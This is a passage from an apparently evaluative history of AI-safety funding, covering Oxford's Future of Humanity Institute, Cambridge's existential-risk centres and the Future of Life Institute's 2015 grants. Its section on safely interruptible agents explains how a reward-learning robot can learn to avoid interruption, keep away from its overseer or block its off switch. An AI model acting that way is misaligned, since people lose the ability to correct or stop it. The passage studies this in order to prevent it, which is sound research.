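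Some of the ideas came from outside FHI. Sandberg wrote that the institute formalised discussions already under way among the few people who worried about AI, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues had begun early, as the previous section described. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, turned the discussions into a careful book that reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and won public praise from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The book also influenced several founders of AI companies, though that influence may not have been good.

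Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* before Open Philanthropy gave FHI any money. He had been at Oxford before Martin's gift and had published on existential risk since 2002, so he might have written something similar without the institute. But Martin's money gave him years without teaching duties and a group of colleagues who discussed his drafts.

### Safely interruptible agents

FHI also did technical work. It hired the mathematician Stuart Armstrong in 2011, and he later co-wrote with three MIRI researchers the paper that introduced corrigibility, so the two organisations share credit for the idea. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which dealt with one small part of corrigibility. A program that learns from rewards may also learn from what happens when people interrupt it, and may start to avoid interruptions.

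Armstrong and Orseau gave the example of a warehouse robot, to which we can add some simple numbers. The robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors or 10 points for going outside to fetch a box. Half the time it rains, and a person forces the robot back inside before it earns anything.

Whether the robot learns the wrong lesson depends on how it calculates the value of going outside. Let r be the immediate reward for an action, s′ the situation that follows, and Q(s′, a) the robot's estimate of the points it will earn if it then takes action a. Two standard methods update the value of the first action towards different targets (leaving out the usual discount for later rewards):

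Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next.

Q-learning: r + the largest Q(s′, a) over all the actions available.

Under Sarsa, the forced returns count. The robot values a trip outside at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points,

which is less than 6, so it learns to stay indoors. Its owner never wanted that. By the same process, a robot could learn to keep away from the person or to block the off switch. Under Q-learning, the robot uses the best action available outside, which is worth 10 points, even on days when someone forced it to do something else. It keeps going outside as if nobody ever interrupted it.

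Armstrong and Orseau call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa has it after a small change.

Though the result is neat and correct, it is far from a method for controlling the machines in Bostrom's book. A robot trained this way gains nothing by blocking the switch, but it also has no reason to avoid breaking it by accident. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the program tries every action in every situation repeatedly, which is impossible outside small, simple settings.

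### AI governance

By the mid-2010s FHI's researchers had concluded that a technical solution might not be enough, because people would still have to choose to use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman illustrated this problem with a mathematical model of teams racing to build powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking less care. They found that when the winner takes all, teams can have an incentive to put speed ahead of caution.

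In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program. Open Philanthropy's general support grant that year paid for part of the program. Dafoe's research agenda, published in 2018, set out the questions the new field should answer. The same year, Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI capabilities that challenged several common beliefs about China's competition with the United States. FHI also hosted the workshop that led to a widely read 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

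The programme also proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to share its profits widely if they ever became extraordinarily large. A company might agree while such profits still seem unlikely, since the promise then costs it little, but it would have much more reason to refuse once the profits arrived.

The programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions, and it continues as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg considered it one of the leading institutions in its field, though as a former colleague he may be partial.

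GovAI may be the best return on Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI. The 2017 grant was about $2 million, only part of which went to the programme, and it came when few other institutions worked on AI governance. The larger 2018 award helped expand a team that already existed.

### The research scholars and other alumni

FHI's staff often found that job applicants were too attached to narrow subjects. In 2018 they opened the Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. FHI also began paying for doctoral students elsewhere in the university, from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff and was running out of room for desks.

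The programme produced some useful research. Two of the scholars worked with the AI researcher Owain Evans on a test of whether language models give truthful answers, which major developers were still using in 2025. But the programme's main purpose was to bring people into the field. Sandberg's report does not include a full list of the scholars and their later careers, which would show how well the programme worked.

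Several well-known alumni have kept working on subjects close to the institute's. The positions listed below come from Ough's book and his earlier article, and some of these people may have changed jobs since.

| Person | Work at FHI | Later post | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Philosophy; wrote *The Precipice* | Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI | 2025 |
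| Fin Moorhouse | Research scholar | Forethought | 2025 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Technical AI safety | Co-founder of a start-up that aims to build safe AI | 2025 |
| Eric Drexler | Future technology | AI governance and strategy | 2025 |
| Anders Sandberg | Future technology and existential risk | Mimir Center, a research institute in Stockholm | 2025 |
| Jan Leike | Technical AI safety | Anthropic, after leading alignment work at OpenAI | 2024 |

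Leike's case shows how easily an institute can get too much credit for its alumni's work. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Companies use the method on nearly all large language models, and *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) presents his work on it as part of FHI's record. But Leike did that work after leaving FHI. The institute deserves some credit for employing him early in his career, though other employers would probably have wanted him too.

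Bostrom himself has left academic life. He told Ough that he was now "a free man" and in no hurry to go back.

### How the institute closed

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the Faculty of Philosophy valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The faculty hired slowly and for the long term, but FHI wanted to hire quickly, often from outside philosophy, and let go of people who did not do well. One administrator counted 308 emails needed to release a single small grant that the donor and the university had both already approved.

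The institute could also be difficult. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Its staff used the wrong email software and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. These were small offences, but Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty, and FHI had few supporters there when it needed them.

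In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. FHI could no longer replace people who left unless it negotiated an exception. It also lost opportunities. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, found a donor willing to fund worldwide forecasts. Accepting the money would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside programmers, and the expansion never happened.

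Open Philanthropy kept funding FHI after the freeze. It gave $3.1 million through the university in 2021 for early-career researchers, and a separate $400,000 through an outside charity for administration. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, the request annoyed the university.

GovAI and Cotton-Barratt both left in 2021. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and for putting his own research ahead of the relationship with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size, before the large grant.

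Two scandals followed. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, turned out to have defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency business, which collapsed in late 2022. Then, in January 2023, Bostrom published his 1996 email to an online discussion group because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In it, he wrote "Blacks are more stupid than whites", said he thought it was true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the sentence.

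Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it. Some FHI staff disliked his apology, in which he said he did not have the expertise to say whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability. Oxford suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

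To save the institute, senior staff considered a separate chief executive, a home in one of Oxford's colleges, a transfer to the physics faculty and complete independence. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff did not want to give up their connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The AI researcher Lewis Hammond learned of the coming closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to collect his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

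Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. Its spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult and that FHI had made an important contribution (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, 2024). When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had privately said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and had denied that the email played any part.

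Most of the evidence about the faculty's motives therefore comes from people whose jobs it had just ended. The dates are more reliable. The faculty imposed the freeze about two years before either the Bankman-Fried affair or the email scandal, which counts against one popular explanation. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* suggested that the Bankman-Fried affair might have affected Oxford's attitude. The affair may have made a rescue harder, as the email probably did.

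Sandberg accepted part of the blame on FHI's behalf. He wrote that the institute had not invested enough in university politics, had several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and had kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew. His account matches what Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh described, which makes it easier to believe.

### The critics

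Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism and now opposes it, has made the harshest charges. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and FHI did much to develop it. Torres called it a "noxious ideology" and compared FHI's work to "eugenics on steroids", a phrase The Guardian used in the headline of a critical 2024 article about the institute. Torres and others treated Bostrom's email as evidence that contempt for some groups of people lay behind the philosophy.

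FHI published a good deal on improving human abilities, including a 2014 paper by Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for intelligence. People who know the history of eugenics have reason to scrutinize such work, especially after reading the email. But the charge does not fit most of FHI's later research well. The case for studying pandemics or AI accidents does not depend on any claim about race or heredity, and FHI had largely moved away from enhancement before Open Philanthropy began funding the institute.

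Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She thought FHI was wrong to treat AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers and should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. Factory farming is an example, because its profits go to a few companies while everyone bears the risk of new diseases. FHI's supporters usually reply that a small institute can do little about such broad causes. That may be true, but FHI sometimes had larger ambitions, such as advising the United Nations on the future of humanity.

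### What the money bought

FHI did its most influential work with relatively little money. By the end of 2016, its researchers had helped to make existential risk an academic subject, started a blog from which the rationalist forum LessWrong grew, surveyed experts on when human-level AI might arrive, and published *Superintelligence*. Its main sources of income for those years totaled about a third of the 2018 award. Bostrom and his colleagues benefited from being early, since a good paper on a subject that almost nobody studies can shape the work that follows.

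The later period was also productive. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought existential risk to a wide audience, and the British prime minister quoted him at the United Nations. Jan Brauner and colleagues published a well-known study in *Science* on which government measures had slowed COVID-19. Researchers started a new programme on whether AI systems could be conscious and deserve moral consideration. Some of this work would have happened on the institute's earlier funding, because Ord and several of the others were already there.

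The 2018 grant achieved much less than it could have. Sandberg wrote, without giving a figure, that a large part of it remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to process new hires and then stopped hiring altogether. A donor who keeps or recovers unspent money can use it elsewhere, so the greater loss was probably the time of the young researchers FHI recruited but could not keep, though many of them went on to related work.

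Open Philanthropy could have foreseen some of this. In 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's survival, and many suggested administrative trouble or something like a hiring freeze. Open Philanthropy was right to make part of the grant depend on hiring. It could also have asked for a written agreement about who controlled appointments, when the faculty was about to receive the largest donation in its history. The 2021 grant for early-career researchers is harder to defend, because the freeze had already begun.

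Oxford was probably the right host in 2005. Because of the university's name, people listened to ideas that most academics considered absurd, and no rich foundation yet existed to support work on them elsewhere. By 2018 the subject was more respectable and the main donor cared little about academic prestige, while the faculty's rules had become more of a burden. GovAI did well after it left the university. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

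A more patient director might have kept FHI open. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group with similar interests, belonged to the same faculty and was still open when FHI closed. But FHI succeeded partly because Bostrom protected eccentric researchers from ordinary academic demands, and an institute that followed the faculty's customs more closely might never have produced FHI's early work.

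## Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre

FHI helped start a similar centre at Cambridge, which is still open. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Three years later, its staff helped win £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which concentrates on AI.

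### Three years without a research team

The founders launched CSER in November 2012, before they had an office or any long-term funding. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a progress report from the following year, describes how they tried to get both. Price asked FHI for help, and in January 2013 they applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. A seed donation from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops, fundraising and part of the time of FHI's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became CSER's acting manager.

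The European application passed two rounds and failed in the last. CSER then announced two more donors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. Their money covered another year of events and grant applications. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, and CSER later grew to a full-time team of fourteen.

These early gifts produced little research. They paid people to keep applying for money, and the applications eventually succeeded. Price and Rees already held senior positions at Cambridge and might have raised the money without Tallinn, but it would probably have taken longer.

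| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | October 2015 – September 2018 | $2,744,668 | Research on managing extreme risks from technology |
| Newton Trust | Five years, awarded in March 2018 | £668,145 | Salaries |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | December 2019 – November 2022 | $1,606,435 | Forecasting global risks and designing policies |
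| Future of Life Institute | Announced in July 2023 | $1,000,000 | Support for the centre, including its director's work |

These funders paid for more than AI work. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* mentions biotechnology alongside AI, and the description of the second grant, the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, adds pandemics and biodiversity loss.

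### The Leverhulme grant

The Leverhulme Trust had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking". Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, developed a proposal with colleagues at CSER and its host, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). The trust announced the award in December 2015.

The new centre was to last ten years. Price became its director, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of machine learning, as his deputy. Nick Bostrom led a branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan one at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell one at Berkeley, so some of the money went to people other donors were also supporting. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected the grant to pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts. He hoped that a decade of funding would let talented people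 make a career in the subject.

The award was worth about $1.5 million a year, nearly half of what the whole field had spent in 2015 by the estimate given earlier. The trust had no particular commitment to AI and would presumably have spent the money on some other academic subject if the Cambridge bid had failed, so nearly all of it was new money for the study of AI. The small donations that kept CSER going before 2015 look very worthwhile because they helped win this award, though Tallinn and the other donors share the credit with the four universities whose professors made the bid attractive.

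But the trust was funding more than AI safety research in the narrow sense. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI would be at the centre's core, but that its remit would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophe. He gave autonomous weapons as an example of a nearer-term problem it would study. CFI's later programmes have covered trust in AI, justice, the stories people tell about intelligent machines, and the nature of intelligence. Its AI: Futures and Responsibility programme, which Ó hÉigeartaigh came to direct, is close to what other donors in this history wanted.

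The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 came from the work on intelligence. Entrants built programs to control a simple creature that searched for food in a simulated arena. The organisers based the tests on animal experiments and did not reveal them in advance. In one kind of test, food rolls behind a wall, and a program that has learned that hidden objects still exist should look for it. The competition has some bearing on safety because a system that has only memorised its training tasks may behave unpredictably elsewhere. However, it measured ability and did not offer a way to make a system safer.

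### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

CSER's best-known work on AI is probably *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which it shares with FHI. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led a group of 26 writers from universities, think tanks and companies, starting with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They asked what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They looked at how current attacks worked, considered which steps a machine could take over, and wrote short fictional scenarios to illustrate the results, but they did not give probabilities.

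Much of the argument is that AI reduces the work an attack takes. A fraudster has to research a person before writing them a convincing email, so only a few victims are worth the trouble. If a program can do the research and the writing, the fraudster can send thousands of such emails. Brundage, Avin and colleagues also expected AI to make new kinds of attack possible, such as imitating a voice or coordinating a large swarm of drones. They thought attackers would be harder to identify because they could act from further away.

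| Forecast in 2018 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programs write personalised fraudulent messages in large numbers | Came true, mostly after large language models became widely available |
| Criminals imitate people's voices | Came true by 2019, when a caller who sounded like his boss persuaded the head of a British energy company to send about €220,000 |
| Propagandists make realistic fake videos of politicians | Came true, though a crude fake of Ukraine's president surrendering fooled few people in 2022 |
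| Terrorists turn commercial robots into weapons | Partly came true, since attackers have used commercial drones, but usually with a human pilot |

In one of the fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a government ministry and finds its target by face recognition. No such attack is known to have happened. The forecasts about deception have been more accurate than those about physical violence, perhaps because software is easier to copy than robots are to obtain and adapt.

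This is a good record for 2018, but the forecasts were fairly safe. They mostly described what could happen and left open how often it would, so a few examples are enough to make them look right. People were already sharing fake videos made with neural networks in late 2017.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues also urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing their work. A year later, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about misuse. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, worked at OpenAI at the time. The report may have influenced the decision, or OpenAI's staff may have reached the same view on their own.

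### How much of CSER's work was about AI?

The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists AI as one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, environmental risks, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. Some work crosses these boundaries, such as a chapter on machine learning and nuclear weapons that Avin co-wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

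The centre's highlights from 2022 had little to do with AI. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), the page on its million-dollar grant, reports 24 publications in 2022 and names two, one on catastrophic climate change and one on preparing for huge volcanic eruptions. More recently, University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS* lists grants to CSER researchers for studying disease outbreaks and lethal humidity. The list is only a sample, so CSER may also have AI grants.

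Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, thought this breadth was a problem. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021), he skimmed the past work of CSER's researchers and sorted them by whether he thought it was valuable for the long-run future. He counted about five whose work he considered valuable, four he was unsure about, and fourteen he called "unaligned or unproductive". By his standard, between 22% and 39% of the researchers were doing valuable work.

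This is weak evidence about the quality of CSER's research. Sempere described his view as an "unmitigated inside view", meaning that he relied on his own judgment without adjusting it for other people's. He told readers that commenters had called it "almost unfairly subjective". He also warned that two of his similar evaluations had contained significant mistakes. His tally could count a volcanologist against CSER even if that person did excellent work on CSER's stated mission.

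Sempere's count is more useful to donors who share his priorities. Most of any general support they gave CSER might go to subjects they cared less about, so they would do better to fund a particular researcher or project. Sempere thought CSER had a small group of strong researchers.

### Influence on British policy

CSER has had access to people in government, but it is hard to find a policy that changed as a result. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group of British parliamentarians that Sempere considered close to CSER, had 75 members by the time he reviewed it. It successfully lobbied the House of Lords to set up a one-year committee on how the country prepares for major risks, with running costs of only about $40,000 in 2020. But the group admitted that it had not yet changed government policy, and CSER was only one of its advisers.

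Cambridge has presented CSER's influence more favorably. British universities periodically submit their research to a national assessment that helps decide how much public money they receive. In the 2021 round, Cambridge submitted *Existential Risk*, a philosophy entry about building a research field and influencing policy. Universities choose their strongest examples, so the entry is poor evidence of how much influence CSER had, but it does indicate that Cambridge saw the centre as an asset.

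According to the Future of Life Institute, CSER also advised the British government, the European Union, the World Health Organization, the UN secretary-general and others on subjects including pandemics, nuclear risks and AI. The institute did not say what any of them did with the advice.

CSER has kept several of the people who started its work on AI. Avin joined in 2015 and is now an assistant research professor there. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director until 2023 and then returned to research on AI governance and safety. Ghahramani went on to lead research at Uber and Google, but he was already a prominent scientist when he joined CFI, so the centre deserves little credit for his later career.

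### From 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER, CFI and a third centre into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which does both research and teaching. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat who had run CFI since 2016, is one of the institute's directors and remains CFI's academic director. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, has taken over the day-to-day leadership of CFI, according to the institute's announcement, *Dr Rachel Adams*. CFI still has partners at Imperial and Berkeley but no longer lists Oxford.

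CSER has been less settled. The Future of Life Institute funded a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. By November 2024 he was leaving for Columbia University, and CSER was looking for a replacement. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025 and was still director in May 2026. She studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to manage catastrophic risks. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* features her launch of an open course on nuclear weapons, so CSER seems unlikely to become mainly an AI centre under her.

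Both centres now depend partly on teaching. Each has a master's degree, and the institute has recruited six new teaching staff across its three centres. Teaching matters particularly for CFI because its ten years of Leverhulme funding are ending. Student fees and teaching posts provide steadier support than a single large grant, but lecturers have less time for research.

### Why Cambridge's centres survived

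FHI did not close for lack of money. The four grants in the table above total about $6.3 million, roughly half of what Open Philanthropy committed to FHI in its 2018 award alone.

The source of the money may have mattered more than the amount. The Leverhulme Trust is well known to British academics, and its grant gave CFI ten years to become an ordinary part of the university. CSER also had backing from within Cambridge. The Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) records five years of support for CSER salaries. The trust funds Cambridge departments and usually expects them to find matching money elsewhere. At Oxford, by contrast, FHI came to depend on a donor with no other stake in the university.

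Oxford and Cambridge also placed their centres in very different parts of the university. FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty, which had to approve appointments in subjects far from its own. CSER began at CRASSH, whose purpose was to bring disciplines together, so a centre that employed both lawyers and biologists was less unusual there. When Cambridge later reorganised, it built an institute around its centres, whereas FHI never found another host.

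The centres' behaviour is harder to compare, because a research centre has little reason to publicise its quarrels while it is still open. Cambridge's founders had the advantage of far more standing in their university than Bostrom had in his. Price held a named chair in philosophy, and Rees had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. CSER has also changed directors several times, which is disruptive but means its future does not depend on how one person gets on with the administration.

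The host department cannot be the whole explanation either, since the Global Priorities Institute outlived FHI in the same Oxford faculty. FHI probably needed an unusually tolerant host and did too little to keep its faculty's support, while CSER and CFI asked for fewer exceptions and had senior professors to make those requests.

A donor might still prefer FHI's record. Nothing from either Cambridge centre has influenced people's thinking about AI as much as *Superintelligence* did. The centres' breadth made them easier for a university to accept, but it also spread their money across many subjects. CSER's survival was not certain either. *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the advertisement for Connelly's successor, offered an initial one-year post and made a permanent one conditional on the success of the new master's degree. The director's duties included securing "longevity for the Centre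 within the University".

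## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research programme

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) divided about $7 million among 37 teams, many of them in ordinary computer science departments. The donors behind MIRI, FHI and the Cambridge centres, by contrast, mostly supported one institution at a time. The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded FLI in 2014, and volunteers did most of its work.

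### The meeting in Puerto Rico

The programme grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, including AI researchers from universities and companies, economists and lawyers. Tallinn paid for the whole event, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The organisers did not announce the conference until it was over and kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, named Elon Musk and all three founders of DeepMind among the guests.

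The participants produced a list of research priorities and an open letter, which called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. More than 8,600 people eventually signed the letter, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. They could support it without believing that AI might kill everyone, because robustness also covers ordinary problems such as self-driving cars failing in snow. This mild wording made the letter easy to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many researchers shared FLI's worries about superintelligence.

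Musk, who co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year, then pledged $10 million for research, about three times what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent in 2015. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the winners, he said the researchers' agreement had persuaded him.

### How the competition worked

FLI invited proposals on 22 January. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) listed topics in law, economics and education, as well as four technical problems. *Verification* means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. *Validity* means making sure that a system that meets those requirements does not also do something unwanted. For example, a delivery robot might always arrive on time, as required, but do so by driving through people's gardens. The other two problems were protecting systems against tampering and keeping people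 in control of them once they are running.

Applicants first sent a short summary, and outside reviewers, mostly professors, decided whom to invite to the second round. Those invited had until 17 May to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages. A panel of experts met in late June to rank the full proposals, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July. About one application in eight succeeded.

FLI asked reviewers to estimate how much good each proposal would do per dollar, and said it would support risky research if the possible benefit was large enough. It also wanted work that the usual funders would not pay for. It named two of these funders: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States, and DARPA, the American military's research agency.

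The grants on FLI's list of winners total $6.7 million. Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. Thirty-two research projects received an average of about $149,000 each, and the other four grants paid for workshops and teaching. Stuart Russell of Berkeley won the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them.

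Open Philanthropy described some flaws in the process in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). FLI had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000 but later told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants began to doubt that a long proposal was worth the effort. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought the pressure to request less money might be one reason.

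It also thought this might explain why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning. Only two of the published project summaries, by Fuxin Li and Kaj Sotala, made deep learning their main subject or tool. Their grants came to about $142,000, or 2% of the total. This now looks like the programme's most serious gap, because nearly all leading AI systems use deep learning. Even in 2015 there was reason to see it as a gap, since deep learning was already the best method for recognising images and speech.

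### What Open Philanthropy's money added

FLI could spend no more than $6 million of Musk's donation on this competition, and it had to spend $2 million in each of three years. A one-year project used only the first year's money, so funding short projects would have left part of the later budgets unspent. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 had no such restriction. Its programme officer Howie Lempel helped rearrange the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year schedule.

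Open Philanthropy's advisor Dario Amodei joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round without his support, and 10 of them advanced. Of those, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either failed or withdrew. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy largely credited its own involvement for the four successes. That seems fair, although it admitted that it was not certain how the proposals would have done without Amodei.

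About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. In 2015 it thought the competition was very unlikely to have funded them without its money. By 2017 it was less sure, because the panel might have funded some of them by cutting other grants. The figure of eight is plausible either way, since eight average project grants would cost $1.19 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

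Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy also considered the competition as a whole and thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and probably would not have happened without the competition. These 13 projects make up 35% of the winners, a good share for a funder that expects most of its risky grants to fail.

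Dewey's view of the other grants was more mixed. He did not think Open Philanthropy would have chosen to fund the six projects on policy and strategy. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, who might well have done similar work anyway. Two more went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and its summer programme for gifted students. Open Philanthropy later funded both directly.

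Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the competition, so he was partly reviewing his own work. Open Philanthropy avoided naming most of the projects to protect the researchers' reputations, so outsiders cannot check whether Dewey's four favourites turned out well.

After a year and a half, FLI reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, though the second figure includes workshops that grant recipients only took part in. Open Philanthropy used the numbers only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety. It thought it had probably contributed little to that exposure, since the competition would have gone ahead anyway. Lempel believed Open Philanthropy's part in the competition had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been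 worth his time.

### Old research under a new label

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety and then carry on as before. The Future of Life Institute had expected this. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) said it would refuse proposals that repackaged a "relatively mainstream AI research program", and would stop funding any it had accepted by mistake.

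This rule is hard to enforce. FLI told reviewers to consider how well qualified each applicant was for the proposed topic, and researchers are usually best qualified for work close to what they already do. Many of them can also truthfully say that their work makes machines safer. For instance, André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University proposed to extend KeYmaera, his software for proving that machines such as cars and aircraft will behave safely. He had already used it to analyse a system that prevents aircraft from colliding, and he wanted to adapt it to machines that rely more heavily on AI. He was open about building on his earlier work, and the research question was a genuine one, but a conventional funder might also have paid for the project.

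Relabelled research may still be valuable, but it would have happened without the grant, so the grant's counterfactual impact is close to zero however good the papers are. Donors cannot detect this from a list of publications. They learn more by asking whether the researchers changed direction, and whether they kept working on safety after the last of these grants ended in August 2018.

### Six recipients, ten years later

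FLI listed the 32 research projects alphabetically by the leader's surname, and the sample here is the six from D to H. It includes Owain Evans and Katja Grace, who are among the better-known recipients, so it probably makes the programme look better than it was.

| Recipient | Institution | Amount | Proposed research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University | $200,000 | AI that notices when a situation is new to it |
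| Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | $250,000 | Reasoning under uncertainty, with guarantees of accuracy |
| Owain Evans | University of Oxford | $227,212 | Learning people's values from their imperfect choices |
| Benya Fallenstein | MIRI | $250,000 | Simple mathematical models of powerful, well-behaved AI |
| Katja Grace | MIRI | $49,310 | AI Impacts, a project on when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow |
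| Seth Herd | University of Colorado | $98,400 | Whether AI modelled on the brain would keep its original goals |

Grace's grant of $49,310 was the smallest of the six. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant, together with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. She planned to compare the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and to collect examples of sudden technological progress. In 2016 she and several colleagues, including Evans, also surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Journalists reported the result widely, and Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The third survey had 2,778 respondents and brought the date for a 50% chance forward to 2047. Other donors helped to keep AI Impacts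 going, but even a small share of the credit would make the grant look well spent.

Evans worked on a flaw in the programs that infer what people want from what they do. These programs usually assume that people choose perfectly. Suppose someone sets out for a café to eat a salad, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The program concludes that the person prefers doughnuts. In a 2016 paper, Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman allowed for temptation by using a standard formula from psychology, in which a reward of size U after a delay of d minutes feels as if it were worth

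U / (1 + kd),

where k measures impatience. Let k be 1, and let the salad be worth 10 points and the doughnut 6. At home, with the shop five minutes away and the café seven, the salad feels worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the doughnut 6/6 = 1, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the salad, now two minutes away, only 10/3 = 3.3. A program that knows about this pattern can work out that the person values the salad more but gave in.

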